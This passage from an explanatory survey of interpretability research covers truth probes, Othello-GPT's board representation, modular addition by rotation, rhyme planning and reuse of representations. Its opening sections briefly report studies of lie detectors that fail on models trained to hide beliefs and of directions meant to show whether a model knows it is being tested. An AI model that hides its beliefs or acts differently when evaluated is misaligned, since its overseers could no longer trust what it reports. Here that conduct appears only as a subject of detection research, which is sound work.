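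The model may also be the cause. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that generalisation across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. Recent models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that they repeat the original answer in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. If a model treats a negated statement like the affirmative one, a probe that accurately reads the model's state will misclassify the negated statement. Researchers should therefore check the model's own answers to the negated statements before attributing errors to the probe. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare their probes with the model's answers.

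Changes other than negation can matter too. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements about how many cities in a list are in a certain country. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57. The activations for five-city lists therefore contained the information needed to classify the statements, but the criterion learned from two-city lists didn't transfer. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the difference.

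When the question "Is the following correct?" came before simple factual statements, the truth probe trained on them had a direction almost perpendicular to that of the probe trained without the question. This difference alone is weak evidence that the representation changed, because a probe's weights also cancel noise. But probes trained without the question also did much worse on activations recorded with it, at least in some layers. The question sometimes improved transfer between kinds of statement. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. A claim about a truth direction should therefore specify the layer, the kind of statement and the prompt.

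*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how strongly a direction can depend on the prompts used to find it. The paper studies directions that supposedly show whether a model can tell it is being tested. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs and put each pair around the same task texts. Two directions from the same pair, each based on half of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37.

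The choice of prompts determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the prompts. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take at least nine pairs of prompts instead of the usual one. The scoring set was also flawed, since a classifier that only counted words separated its two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël makes no claim about whether models represent being evaluated and did not test truth directions. But researchers often compute truth directions by the same subtraction, so they have reason to repeat it with many prompts.

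Whether a statement is true also tends to correlate with whether a speaker would say it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) broke this correlation by having three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers both came from the same character. Those probes may have been detecting the character rather than whether the answer was true.

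In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested activation-based detectors on 13 models that had learned to hide certain beliefs, which he confirmed from their written reasoning. The detectors had done better with more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on these 13. Together, the results support truth directions for short factual statements, in the right layers and under stated prompts, but not a general detector of truth or lying.

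### Testing for misrepresentation

A researcher can apply Harding's misrepresentation criterion by examining the network's errors, in four steps:

1. Collect inputs that the network gets wrong.
2. Read the value of the property from the suspect state.
3. Where that value is wrong, change it to the right one and leave other properties alone.
4. Check whether the network's answer is now right.

Harding defines the third step with probes. In the "waltzes" example, where BERT wrongly calls a sentence ungrammatical, suppose a probe of its activation gives that word a probability of 0.2 of being a noun and 0.8 of being a verb. Let q be the value the researcher wants the state to represent, g the probe, h the activation and a(h) the edited activation. A *modify* intervention has to bring the probe's reading closer to q:

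D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When q gives one label a probability of 1, D is −log of the probability the probe assigns to that label. If the edit raises the probability of "noun" from 0.2 to 0.7, D falls from 1.61 to 0.36. The intervention must also barely change the readings of probes for other properties. A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention in which q is the true value. On Harding's definition, the activation misrepresents the word's part of speech if a correct intervention improves the output, here by making BERT more likely to call the sentence grammatical.

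Strictly, the inequality has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for how later layers read the activation. Nobody can check them all, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample. The researcher also has to choose which other properties to monitor.

Copying an activation from another sentence isn't an adequate substitute, because it assumes that the network represented the property correctly in that sentence and that the two activations represent everything else the same way. Harding adds that such a swap shows what would happen if the state were as it was in a different case, whereas explaining the error requires knowing what would happen if the state were correct in this one.

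The second step, reading the value, shows whether the model misrepresented the subject's number or erred for another reason. Suppose pythia-1b prefers "are" whenever a + c is positive, where a is the number signal, normally 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and c is the contribution of everything else. After one plural subject, a = −1 and c = 0.2, so the total is −0.8 and the model wrongly prefers "is". Correcting a to 1 raises the total to 1.2 and fixes the answer. After another plural subject, a = 1 and c = −1.5, so the total is −0.5 and the answer is wrong again, even though a is already correct. Raising a to 2 would bring the total to 0.5 and produce "are", so fixing the answer by changing a doesn't show that the model had misrepresented the subject's number.

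| Value read from the state | Answer after correction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The state misrepresents the property, and this explains the error |
| Wrong | Still wrong | The answer doesn't depend on this state, or there is another fault |
| Right | No correction needed | The fault lies elsewhere, for example in how later layers use the state |

The probe can also be wrong, so it helps to use its errors to predict the network's. If the shape detector misclassifies a dax's ovals as rectangles, the classifier should output "blick", the name for the same arrangement of rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick checked for this at each layer, using the detectors and a new classifier. In most of their networks, the classifier's outputs were only weakly related to the detectors' until the final layer, even where the two had similar error rates. They call the result inconclusive,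 because a detector and a classifier that both give near-random outputs will disagree even if they depend on the same state. Comparing only errors where the detector is confident would reduce that problem.

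## Establishing inference in Othello and modular addition networks

A network can classify a case by checking it against a criterion. To make an inference, it must also work out something that its represented state or rule doesn't list. For example, a railway map shows which stations are next to each other, but a traveller has to work out a route across the country.

For most systems that make inferences, there are too many possible questions to test them all. If researchers can identify how a system derives its answers and show that the procedure works, they have a reason to trust answers that nobody has checked.

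### Reading a map

Wu illustrates the idea with a program that reads a map of six locations. Suppose passages connect A–B, B–C, A–D, D–E, E–C and C–F. The program stores a table of these connections and finds routes by breadth-first search:

1. Put the starting location in a queue.
2. Take the first location from the queue and look up its neighbours.
3. Record each neighbour that is new, along with the location that led to it, and add it to the end of the queue.
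4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

Starting from A, the program records B and D, then C (from B) and E (from D), then F (from C). When it examines E, it ignores the passage to C because it already has a route there. Tracing the records back from F gives A–B–C–F, which is shorter than A–D–E–C–F.

The program answers every such question correctly. Each recorded link is a real passage, so every route it reports exists. It also finds every reachable location. It starts with the only location zero steps away, and once it has found all the locations n steps away, it examines all their neighbours and so finds everything n + 1 steps away. Because it finds nearer locations before more distant ones, the first route it records to a location is a shortest one. The search stops because the map is finite and each location enters the queue only once.

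A map of six locations has 30 ordered pairs of start and destination, few enough to test, but the same argument also covers all 999,000 pairs on a map of 1,000 locations. The argument assumes that the map is accurate, that the program carries out the steps correctly, and that it has enough time and memory. It covers whether a route exists and which route has the fewest steps, but not which is fastest if some passages take longer than others. It also doesn't show that the program could draw a map of somewhere new.

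Researchers rarely find such a clean procedure in a neural network. Wu accepts that an approximate mechanism may justify only predictions that could be wrong, about a certain range of inputs, and asks researchers to say which kind of support they have.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a procedure for which a nearly complete argument is possible. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers run from 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 ordered pairs. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

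The network soon memorised the training pairs, getting all of them right while still failing on most of the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The trained network adds by rotation. Imagine a clock hand that has turned a/113 of the way round. Turning it by another b/113 makes it point to the answer, because complete turns make no difference. The network uses five such clocks, on which the hand turns k times as far, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each clock, the number a corresponds to the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The calculation has four steps:

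1. The embedding represents a and b by the cosines and sines of their angles on each clock.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities

   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

3. The output weights compare the total angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

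   cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b))sin(wₖc)

4. The network adds the results from the five clocks and chooses the answer with the highest total.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single clock would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. On the clock with k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five clocks have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6.

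Nanda and colleagues found these quantities in the network's weights and activations. The embedding had substantial components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the answers with an error below 0.55%. Along each of those directions, the cosine or sine of the total angle accounted for 93–98% of the variation in the neurons' activity.

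They also intervened on the network. When they removed the five key frequencies, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. This shows that the network depends on those five frequencies and needs little else. In another test, the researchers replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3. The sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores, and using it lowered the loss on the test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the sum leaves out was apparently making the predictions slightly worse.

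The ideal procedure is correct for every pair because 113 is prime, so each cosine equals 1 only for the correct answer. The network follows this procedure approximately, so a proof about the network would also have to show that the deviations never outweigh the correct answer's lead. That proof is unnecessary here because a computer can quickly test the network on all 12,769 pairs. Beyond what this test shows, the explanation gives a reason why the network succeeds on pairs that were absent from its training.

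Accuracy alone would not have shown which procedure the network used. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier evidence that networks without attention can learn modular addition by algorithms that don't use these identities. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports the Fourier method in a different kind of network, one that generates images and adds numbers shown as pictures.

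The network's training history also shows why a failed test can mislead. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, formation of the circuit, and a cleanup phase in which the memorised material fades. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, after the network had learned the general mechanism. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), interference from the memorised solution had been hiding that mechanism. A researcher testing the network shortly before the jump would have seen it fail on new pairs, although the parts needed to add them were largely in place. This failure meets Millière and Rathkopf's condition for being excused, because its cause lies outside the mechanism that explains the successes.

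The results support the claim that the frozen network can infer the sum of any two numbers from 0 to 112, but not that it could work out a different operation from a few examples.

### A network that plays Othello without a board

The inputs in modular addition stay the same throughout the calculation, but the board game Othello requires a network to track a position that changes with every move. Two players, one black and one white, place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

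In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3". The lists didn't include the colours of the discs or the rules of the game. The network's only task was to predict the next move from 60 possible moves, one for each square that is empty at the start. The researchers trained one version on about 140,000 real games and another on 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves. The version trained on synthetic games predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time.

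A list of moves determines the board but doesn't directly show each disc's current colour. That colour can change many times after the disc is placed, and the legal moves depend on it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 26.2% on an untrained copy of the network and 1.7% on the trained one. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, so the network appeared to represent the board in a nonlinear form.

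The problem was the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onward.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on whether discs are labelled by colour or as "mine" and "yours". Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m × t = 1, so the black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum of m and t can separate the two groups, so a linear probe will fail to identify the colour even if it can read m and t perfectly. A nonlinear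 probe can multiply them. Labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" also suits the game, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

Garg later asked how much of the probes' accuracy came from simply knowing who had placed each disc. His floor for the board used that information but ignored every change of colour. He compared it with the linear probes:

| Labels | Floor without colour changes | Linear probe | Share of headroom recovered |
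|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Mine, yours or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The first probe did worse than a method that never turns over a disc, so it gives no evidence that the network keeps track of the colour changes. The second probe gives strong evidence that it does. With the black and white labels, a nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the headroom, a more modest result than the original error rate of 1.7% might suggest, though Garg trained his own probes.

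### Editing the board

These probes show that the board state can be read from the network's activations. To show that the network infers legal moves from its representation of the board, researchers have to change how it represents a disc and check whether the predicted moves change to match the altered board.

In Othello's opening position, for example, White has discs on D4 and E5, Black has discs on E4 and D5, and Black moves first. The legal moves are C4, D3, E6 and F5. Suppose we turn the disc on D4 black in the network's activations, without changing the list of moves it receives as input. C4 and D3 should no longer be legal, because both relied on trapping the white disc on D4. F6 should become legal, because a black disc there would trap E5 between itself and the newly black D4.

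Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited boards in this way, and the network's predictions changed accordingly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then made such edits with vector arithmetic, by adding a direction to the activation to turn "yours" into "mine". These results are good evidence that the network uses the represented board to choose moves.

Some of the edited boards could never occur in a real game. The one above is an example, since each player always has two discs before the first move. The network can't be repeating a continuation it saw in training, because no training game could have reached such a board. The unused pairs provide the same kind of support in modular addition. Editing toward an impossible board may also make the activations unnatural, so a failed edit would be hard to interpret. A successful edit is more informative, because a hidden pathway would have to produce the correct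 set of moves for many different boards.

The edits support the claim that the network trained on synthetic games infers the legal next moves from the current board. This claim doesn't extend to playing well, because the synthetic games consist of random legal moves, so the ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Whether this inference amounts to understanding the game is a separate question.

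### One rule or many

The edits don't show how the network gets from the board to the moves. In 2024, Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each apply to one part of the board. For example, one neuron in an early layer seems to follow the rule that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. Some neurons in later layers respond to specific lines of discs that make a particular move legal.

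In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this reading on a larger scale. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of questions about the board such as "Is E2 mine?" In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced those neurons with the trees' outputs, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

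A finer experiment used two lines that could each make the same move legal, and switched off the neurons that responded to one of them. The probability of the move outside the centre of the board fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions that depended on the targeted line, and in 8% of those that depended on the other. The neurons do roughly what their trees suggest. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the targeted positions, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one, found by other researchers, that passes changes of ownership from move to move and doesn't follow local rules.

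I think the bag of heuristics is compatible with a represented board, although people sometimes present them as alternatives. Most of these heuristics take the state of the board as their input. Local rules can also cover every case. By my count, there are only 960 combinations of a playable square, a direction and a number of trapped discs, so a network with a correct rule for each would always identify the legal moves, given an accurate board.

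The local rules do change the justification for answers that nobody has tested. A single argument about breadth-first search covers every pair of locations. But if Othello-GPT has separate rules, showing that it handles one diagonal correctly is little evidence that it handles another, and each rule could have its own gaps. The evidence for inference in new positions is therefore partly statistical. The network has succeeded on a very large sample of positions, and researchers have found mechanisms that explain many of those successes, but they haven't shown that the rules cover every case.

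### Different openings, same board

Two sequences of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. The same moves are legal from then on, so a network that infers its moves from the board should treat the two sequences alike.

Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks for this kind of coherence, and *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises the results. The network trained on real championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The network trained on synthetic games didn't fail in these ways.

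The championship network can therefore predict moves in games like those it has seen, but its success there doesn't show that it infers them from a coherent representation of the board. The results do strengthen the case that the synthetic network makes this inference. Researchers who make claims about Othello-GPT's board representation should specify whether they mean the championship or the synthetic version.

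It's less clear what makes the two networks differ. Real players avoid most legal moves, so their games cover a narrow range of positions, but the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on both sets of games. These are the error rates for models with no earlier training on text:

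| Training games | Illegal predictions, one move | Illegal predictions, two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Championship, full set | 3.6–5.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Synthetic, 200,000 games | 13.6–21.2% | 43.6–48.6% |
| Synthetic, full set | Below 0.1% | 2.8–5.5% |

With 200,000 synthetic games, the models made more errors than with the smaller championship set. The quantity of data evidently matters a great deal. The comparison with the championship set isn't quite fair, because each model was tested on the kind of games it was trained on, and real games may be easier to predict. The last column shows that a model can predict one move almost perfectly and still do worse on two. If errors on the two moves were independent, a model with a one-move error rate below 0.1% would fail on a pair less than 0.2% of the time.

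Yuan and Søgaard also found that the different models' internal representations were similar after a linear transformation, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. This similarity shows that the models learn a common structure, but the board edits are better evidence that a model uses it.

Coherence tests have also shown that these networks tend not to distinguish clearly between different boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation based on training. At each point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. It seems that a network that has to predict only the next move doesn't need to represent the other squares.

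Rofin and colleagues distinguish three ways that training can improve the representation of a square:

- **Direct learning:** the square helps the network predict the next move.
- **Pre-caching:** attention at later positions can use the information about the square to predict later moves.
- **Circuit sharing:** the network uses the same parameters at every position, so what it learns where a square matters also operates where it doesn't.

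The direct contribution was positive for squares that affected the next moves and indistinguishable from zero for the others. The remaining two contributions were positive for both groups. The network therefore represents the whole board, but some squares less accurately than others. At every layer, linear probes were more accurate for the squares that affected the next moves, and the gap grew in the later layers.

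An edit that changes the legal next moves must involve a square that matters immediately, and the network represents those squares best. To test whether the network also keeps the rest of the board for later use, a researcher could edit a disc that has no immediate effect, continue the game until the disc matters, and then check the predictions.

### Two sets of rules

In all these experiments, the rules stay the same, which makes it hard to tell a represented board from the procedure that operates on it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separated the two by training single networks on pairs of games with the same board but different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, whereas in ordinary Othello all of them do. In another, DelFlank, players must move next to one of their own discs, and trapped discs are removed.

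The mixed networks learned both games almost perfectly. To edit a square, the researchers added its probe direction to the activations at all eight layers. A direction learned from one game changed the predictions in the other nearly as well as that game's own direction did. This suggests that the networks apply both sets of rules to a shared representation of the board. Chawla and colleagues warn that editing every layer at once may be a stronger intervention than necessary, so the experiment is less informative about where the networks store the board.

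Many sequences of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so the network has to infer which game is being played as well as what is on the board. Chawla and colleagues traced this inference to a short path through the network. Neurons in layer 4 respond to squares whose contents differ between the two games, and one attention head and the neurons in layer 5 pass that signal on. The researchers then steered this path on new sequences, before any move had revealed which game was being played.

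They measured the effect on moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Without intervention, the moves legal in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of the probability assigned to such moves. Steering towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip reduced it to 0.01. Steering a different head in the same layer had no effect, so the path is specific, though it's much easier to push the network towards NoMidFlip than towards ordinary Othello.

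A test of overall accuracy would barely have detected this path. Removing it lowered the total probability of valid moves from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability of moves valid only in the wrong game roughly a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

The network trained on both ordinary Othello and DelFlank handled ambiguity differently. A random game of DelFlank soon becomes illegal in ordinary Othello, so a long sequence that is legal in both almost certainly comes from the ordinary game. On such sequences, probes in layer 5 decoded the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. Steering the network towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%. The network had apparently selected the more likely game early, instead of representing both boards.

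These results support a more specific claim about inference than the original edits do. The network can use the moves so far to select one of two rule sets it learned in training, and then predict moves under that set. The experiment doesn't test whether it could infer a third set from examples. Chawla and colleagues used one size of network and equal numbers of games from each variant, and never mixed more than two variants.

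### When Othello-GPT breaks the rules

A network that usually infers legal moves still gives some probability to illegal ones. Cao and colleagues sorted these into moves to occupied squares, moves to empty squares that trap nothing, and moves that only the other player could make. Averaged over 1,000 games, the probability that the network trained on synthetic games would make an illegal move stayed low but rose as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

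This is compatible with an accuracy above 99%, because a network can rank a legal move first and still assign some probability to illegal ones. The rise towards the end also suggests that a claim about inference should specify the stage of the game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found hints that the network uses additional circuits to predict legal moves in the endgame, so evidence about its mechanism in the opening may not apply there.

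Cao and colleagues then tested whether illegal moves could be detected from the network's activations. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of violation. The researchers also tried a method that needed no labelled examples, in which they measured how far the activation moved between successive turns and looked for a change in that distance around the suspect move. This detected illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. It worked better on moves that trapped nothing (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Applying the same method to the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75.

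Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to later work, so these results don't show that the network uses information about legality to choose moves. A useful next step would be to apply the test for misrepresentation to particular violations, to find out whether the network represented the board incorrectly or applied faulty rules to a correct representation.

### Choosing the rhyme first

The games have exact rules, so researchers know which inferences are correct. Language rarely provides such a standard, but rhyme comes close because it constrains the last word of a line. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

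Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme, rather than writing most of the line and then looking for a word that rhymed. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", although it no longer rhymed.

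The interventions changed both the last word and the wording that led up to it. This supports the claim that, in this couplet, the model used a representation of the ending to choose the words before it. Adding "green" is weaker evidence about normal behaviour than suppressing "rabbit", because "green" wasn't an ending the model was already representing. Neither result shows that the model plans whole poems or plans in every kind of text.

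Rofin and colleagues are sceptical that language models' ability to predict several tokens ahead comes from planning. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and estimated how much each of its features affected the next token compared with later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The features with more influence on later tokens contributed less to the map's predictions. They take this as strong evidence that the model can predict later tokens because information useful for the next token also happens to be useful for later ones.

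That may well be true of most text, but it's not a good reason to reject the rhyme result. A correlation across thousands of features could miss a mechanism that matters mainly at the ends of lines of verse, and Gemma may not work as Claude does. When the researchers changed the proposed ending in the couplet, the line changed to fit it, which is more direct evidence than a correlation.

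## Establishing reuse across tasks

Othello-GPT uses its represented board for one task, predicting legal moves. A representation is reused when the model also uses it for a different task. In pythia-1b, for example, a noun's number matters for predicting pronouns as well as verbs. After "I lost the keys to the cabinet, so I need to find", a likely next word is "them", but if "keys" is changed to "key", a likely next word is "it". The model would be reusing its representation of number if it chose the pronoun with the same signal that it uses for verbs.

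A researcher could look for this in three ways, and people use the word "reuse" for all three results:

| What the researcher does | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new predictor to choose "it" or "them" from the model's activations | **A new reader succeeds** | The activations hold number in a form that this reader can use |
| Switches off attention heads and records which ones matter for verbs and which for pronouns | **The components overlap** | Both tasks depend on the shared heads, though perhaps for different reasons |
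| Copies the number value from a verb prompt into a pronoun prompt | **A patched value works** | The model's own pronoun processing responds to the value that it uses for verbs |

Component overlap and cross-task patching give evidence about what pythia-1b does by itself. A new reader replaces the model's later layers, so the capacity to choose pronouns belongs to the frozen network and the reader together. As with any probe, part of that capacity may come from the reader's training.

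### Reuse relative to a family of tasks

For an engineer who wants to adapt a network to a new job, a new reader may be all that matters. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, offer a theory of when this works. It starts from a stated family H of future tasks, and treats two inputs x and x′ as equivalent if every task in the family gives them the same answer:

x ~ x′ if and only if h(x) = h(x′) for every task h in H

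Adding tasks to a family can split groups of inputs but never merge them. For example, if the only task is to tell singular from plural, the words "key", "keys", "dog" and "dogs" form two groups, {key, dog} and {keys, dogs}. If the family also includes choosing between "who" and "which", each word needs its own group.

If a network produces the same activation for "key" and "dog", that activation can still support the number task perfectly, but no reader, however powerful, can use it to tell the two words apart. A claim that a representation is reusable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

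The representation has to keep the distinctions, and the reader has to be able to interpret them the same way for every input. Suppose a network stores grammatical number as 1 for plural and −1 for singular, but reverses the signs for half of its inputs. Anyone who knows which inputs are reversed can recover the number exactly, but a reader that receives only the value 1 can't determine whether it means singular or plural. If the network reversed the signs for every input, the reader could learn the opposite rule.

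Meng and colleagues tested this by applying reversible transformations to the activations of frozen networks. Using the same transformation for every input left the reuse score unchanged at 0.41. The score fell to 0.34 with two transformations, 0.18 with eight, and 0.02 when the transformation varied from input to input. Undoing the transformations restored the original score every time. The experimenters introduced the inconsistency themselves, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common in trained networks.

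The kind of reader also matters, as the disc colours in Othello-GPT showed. A linear reader can even do worse when the network stores more information. If the new task is to say whether two bits differ, a linear reader can always be right when the network stores only the answer, but it is wrong at least a quarter of the time when the network stores the two bits instead.

### Equal on the old task, unequal on new ones

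CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 broader groups of five. Meng and colleagues used it to compare pairs of networks that did equally well on their original task. One network in each pair trained on that task alone, and the other also had to preserve a state that later tasks were expected to need. The researchers then discarded each network's final step, froze the rest and trained new readers.

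Across nine pairs of networks, performance on the original task differed by 0.0036 on average. When the new readers had only a few labelled examples, reuse was 0.17 higher for the networks with the extra training. One could not have predicted this difference from the networks' performance on the original task.

Another experiment varied how finely the extra training distinguished the five classes within each broad group. These are the average reuse scores for two designs of image network:

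| How the extra training divided the five classes | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 0.267 | 0.281 |
| 3 + 2 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 0.300 | 0.308 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0.308 | 0.322 |
| All five separate | 0.321 | 0.326 |

Reuse rose with each finer division, and the overall trend was upward in all five sets of training runs for each design. The divisions describe what the researchers trained the networks to learn, which isn't necessarily what the networks retained. The gain was only about five points, so the networks with the coarsest training must already have retained much of what the readers could use.

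On other tasks, the extra training lowered the average score. With Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, every network scored 100% on its original task. But on 1,004 combinations of new rules and tests, networks trained to preserve a particular state averaged 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the others. Which network is more reusable depends on the new tasks, as the theory predicts.

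The result also depends on how much training data the reader has. On tasks that used the preserved state, the extra training improved reuse by 0.17 when readers were trained on 1 to 16 examples per state. With full training data, the improvement was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. With enough examples, a reader could evidently compensate for most of what the less suitable networks lacked. A report of successful reuse should therefore state how many examples the reader was trained on.

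### How much overlap to expect by chance

To find out whether a network itself relies on the same parts in two tasks, researchers can identify the components that matter in each and count how many are the same. Some overlap will occur by chance. If a model has N attention heads and the two tasks depend on m and n of them, two random selections would share on average

expected overlap = m × n / N

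The percentage of attention heads that two tasks share is weak evidence of reuse unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 50 heads, drawn from 1,000, would share an average of 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 heads, or 5% of each set, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Ten shared heads would therefore be far more than chance predicts. But if each task depended on 800 of the 1,000 heads, random sets of that size would share an average of 640, or 80% of each set.

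The heads that matter for each task may also come from the same few layers. If both sets of 50 come from the same 200 heads, they will share 12.5 heads on average by chance. A fair comparison uses random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original sets.

Much of the current work on overlap starts from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). It compares indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person who receives something, with a task in which it has to name the colour of one of several objects. About 78% of the important attention heads were the same in both tasks, and interventions suggested that they worked in largely the same way. Random sets of heads would have shared only 20% on average, even if each task had used a fifth of the model's heads.

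Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether two tasks relied on the same attention heads by selecting heads on one task and measuring whether interfering with them impaired the other. For the first task, they gave Pythia-410M long strings of repeated letters, such as 50 Bs followed by 150 Cs, and looked for heads through which the letter counts affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no". For the second, they gave it sixteen short reports, for example some saying that an item was open and others that it was closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other.

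Switching off eight heads chosen using only the letter strings lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points. Switching off random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by 0.8 points. This is good evidence that some of the same heads matter in both tasks, though the fall leaves most of the model's performance on the reports unexplained.

Transfer was much less reliable between different orderings of the letters. Li and colleagues scored how well patching a set of heads reproduced the effect of changing the counts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the heads alone. When they used eight heads chosen for one ordering on another, the scores ranged from 0.89 to −0.84. Patching heads that matter for counting evidence in one ordering can therefore reproduce the effect in another less well than leaving them alone.

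### One head, two messages

An attention head that matters in two tasks may carry different information in each. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. The output of one head in layer 16, translated into the model's vocabulary, corresponds to words such as "cities" when the model has to name a country's capital, and "companies" when it has to name the company that makes a product. An overlap count would record this head as shared despite the difference.

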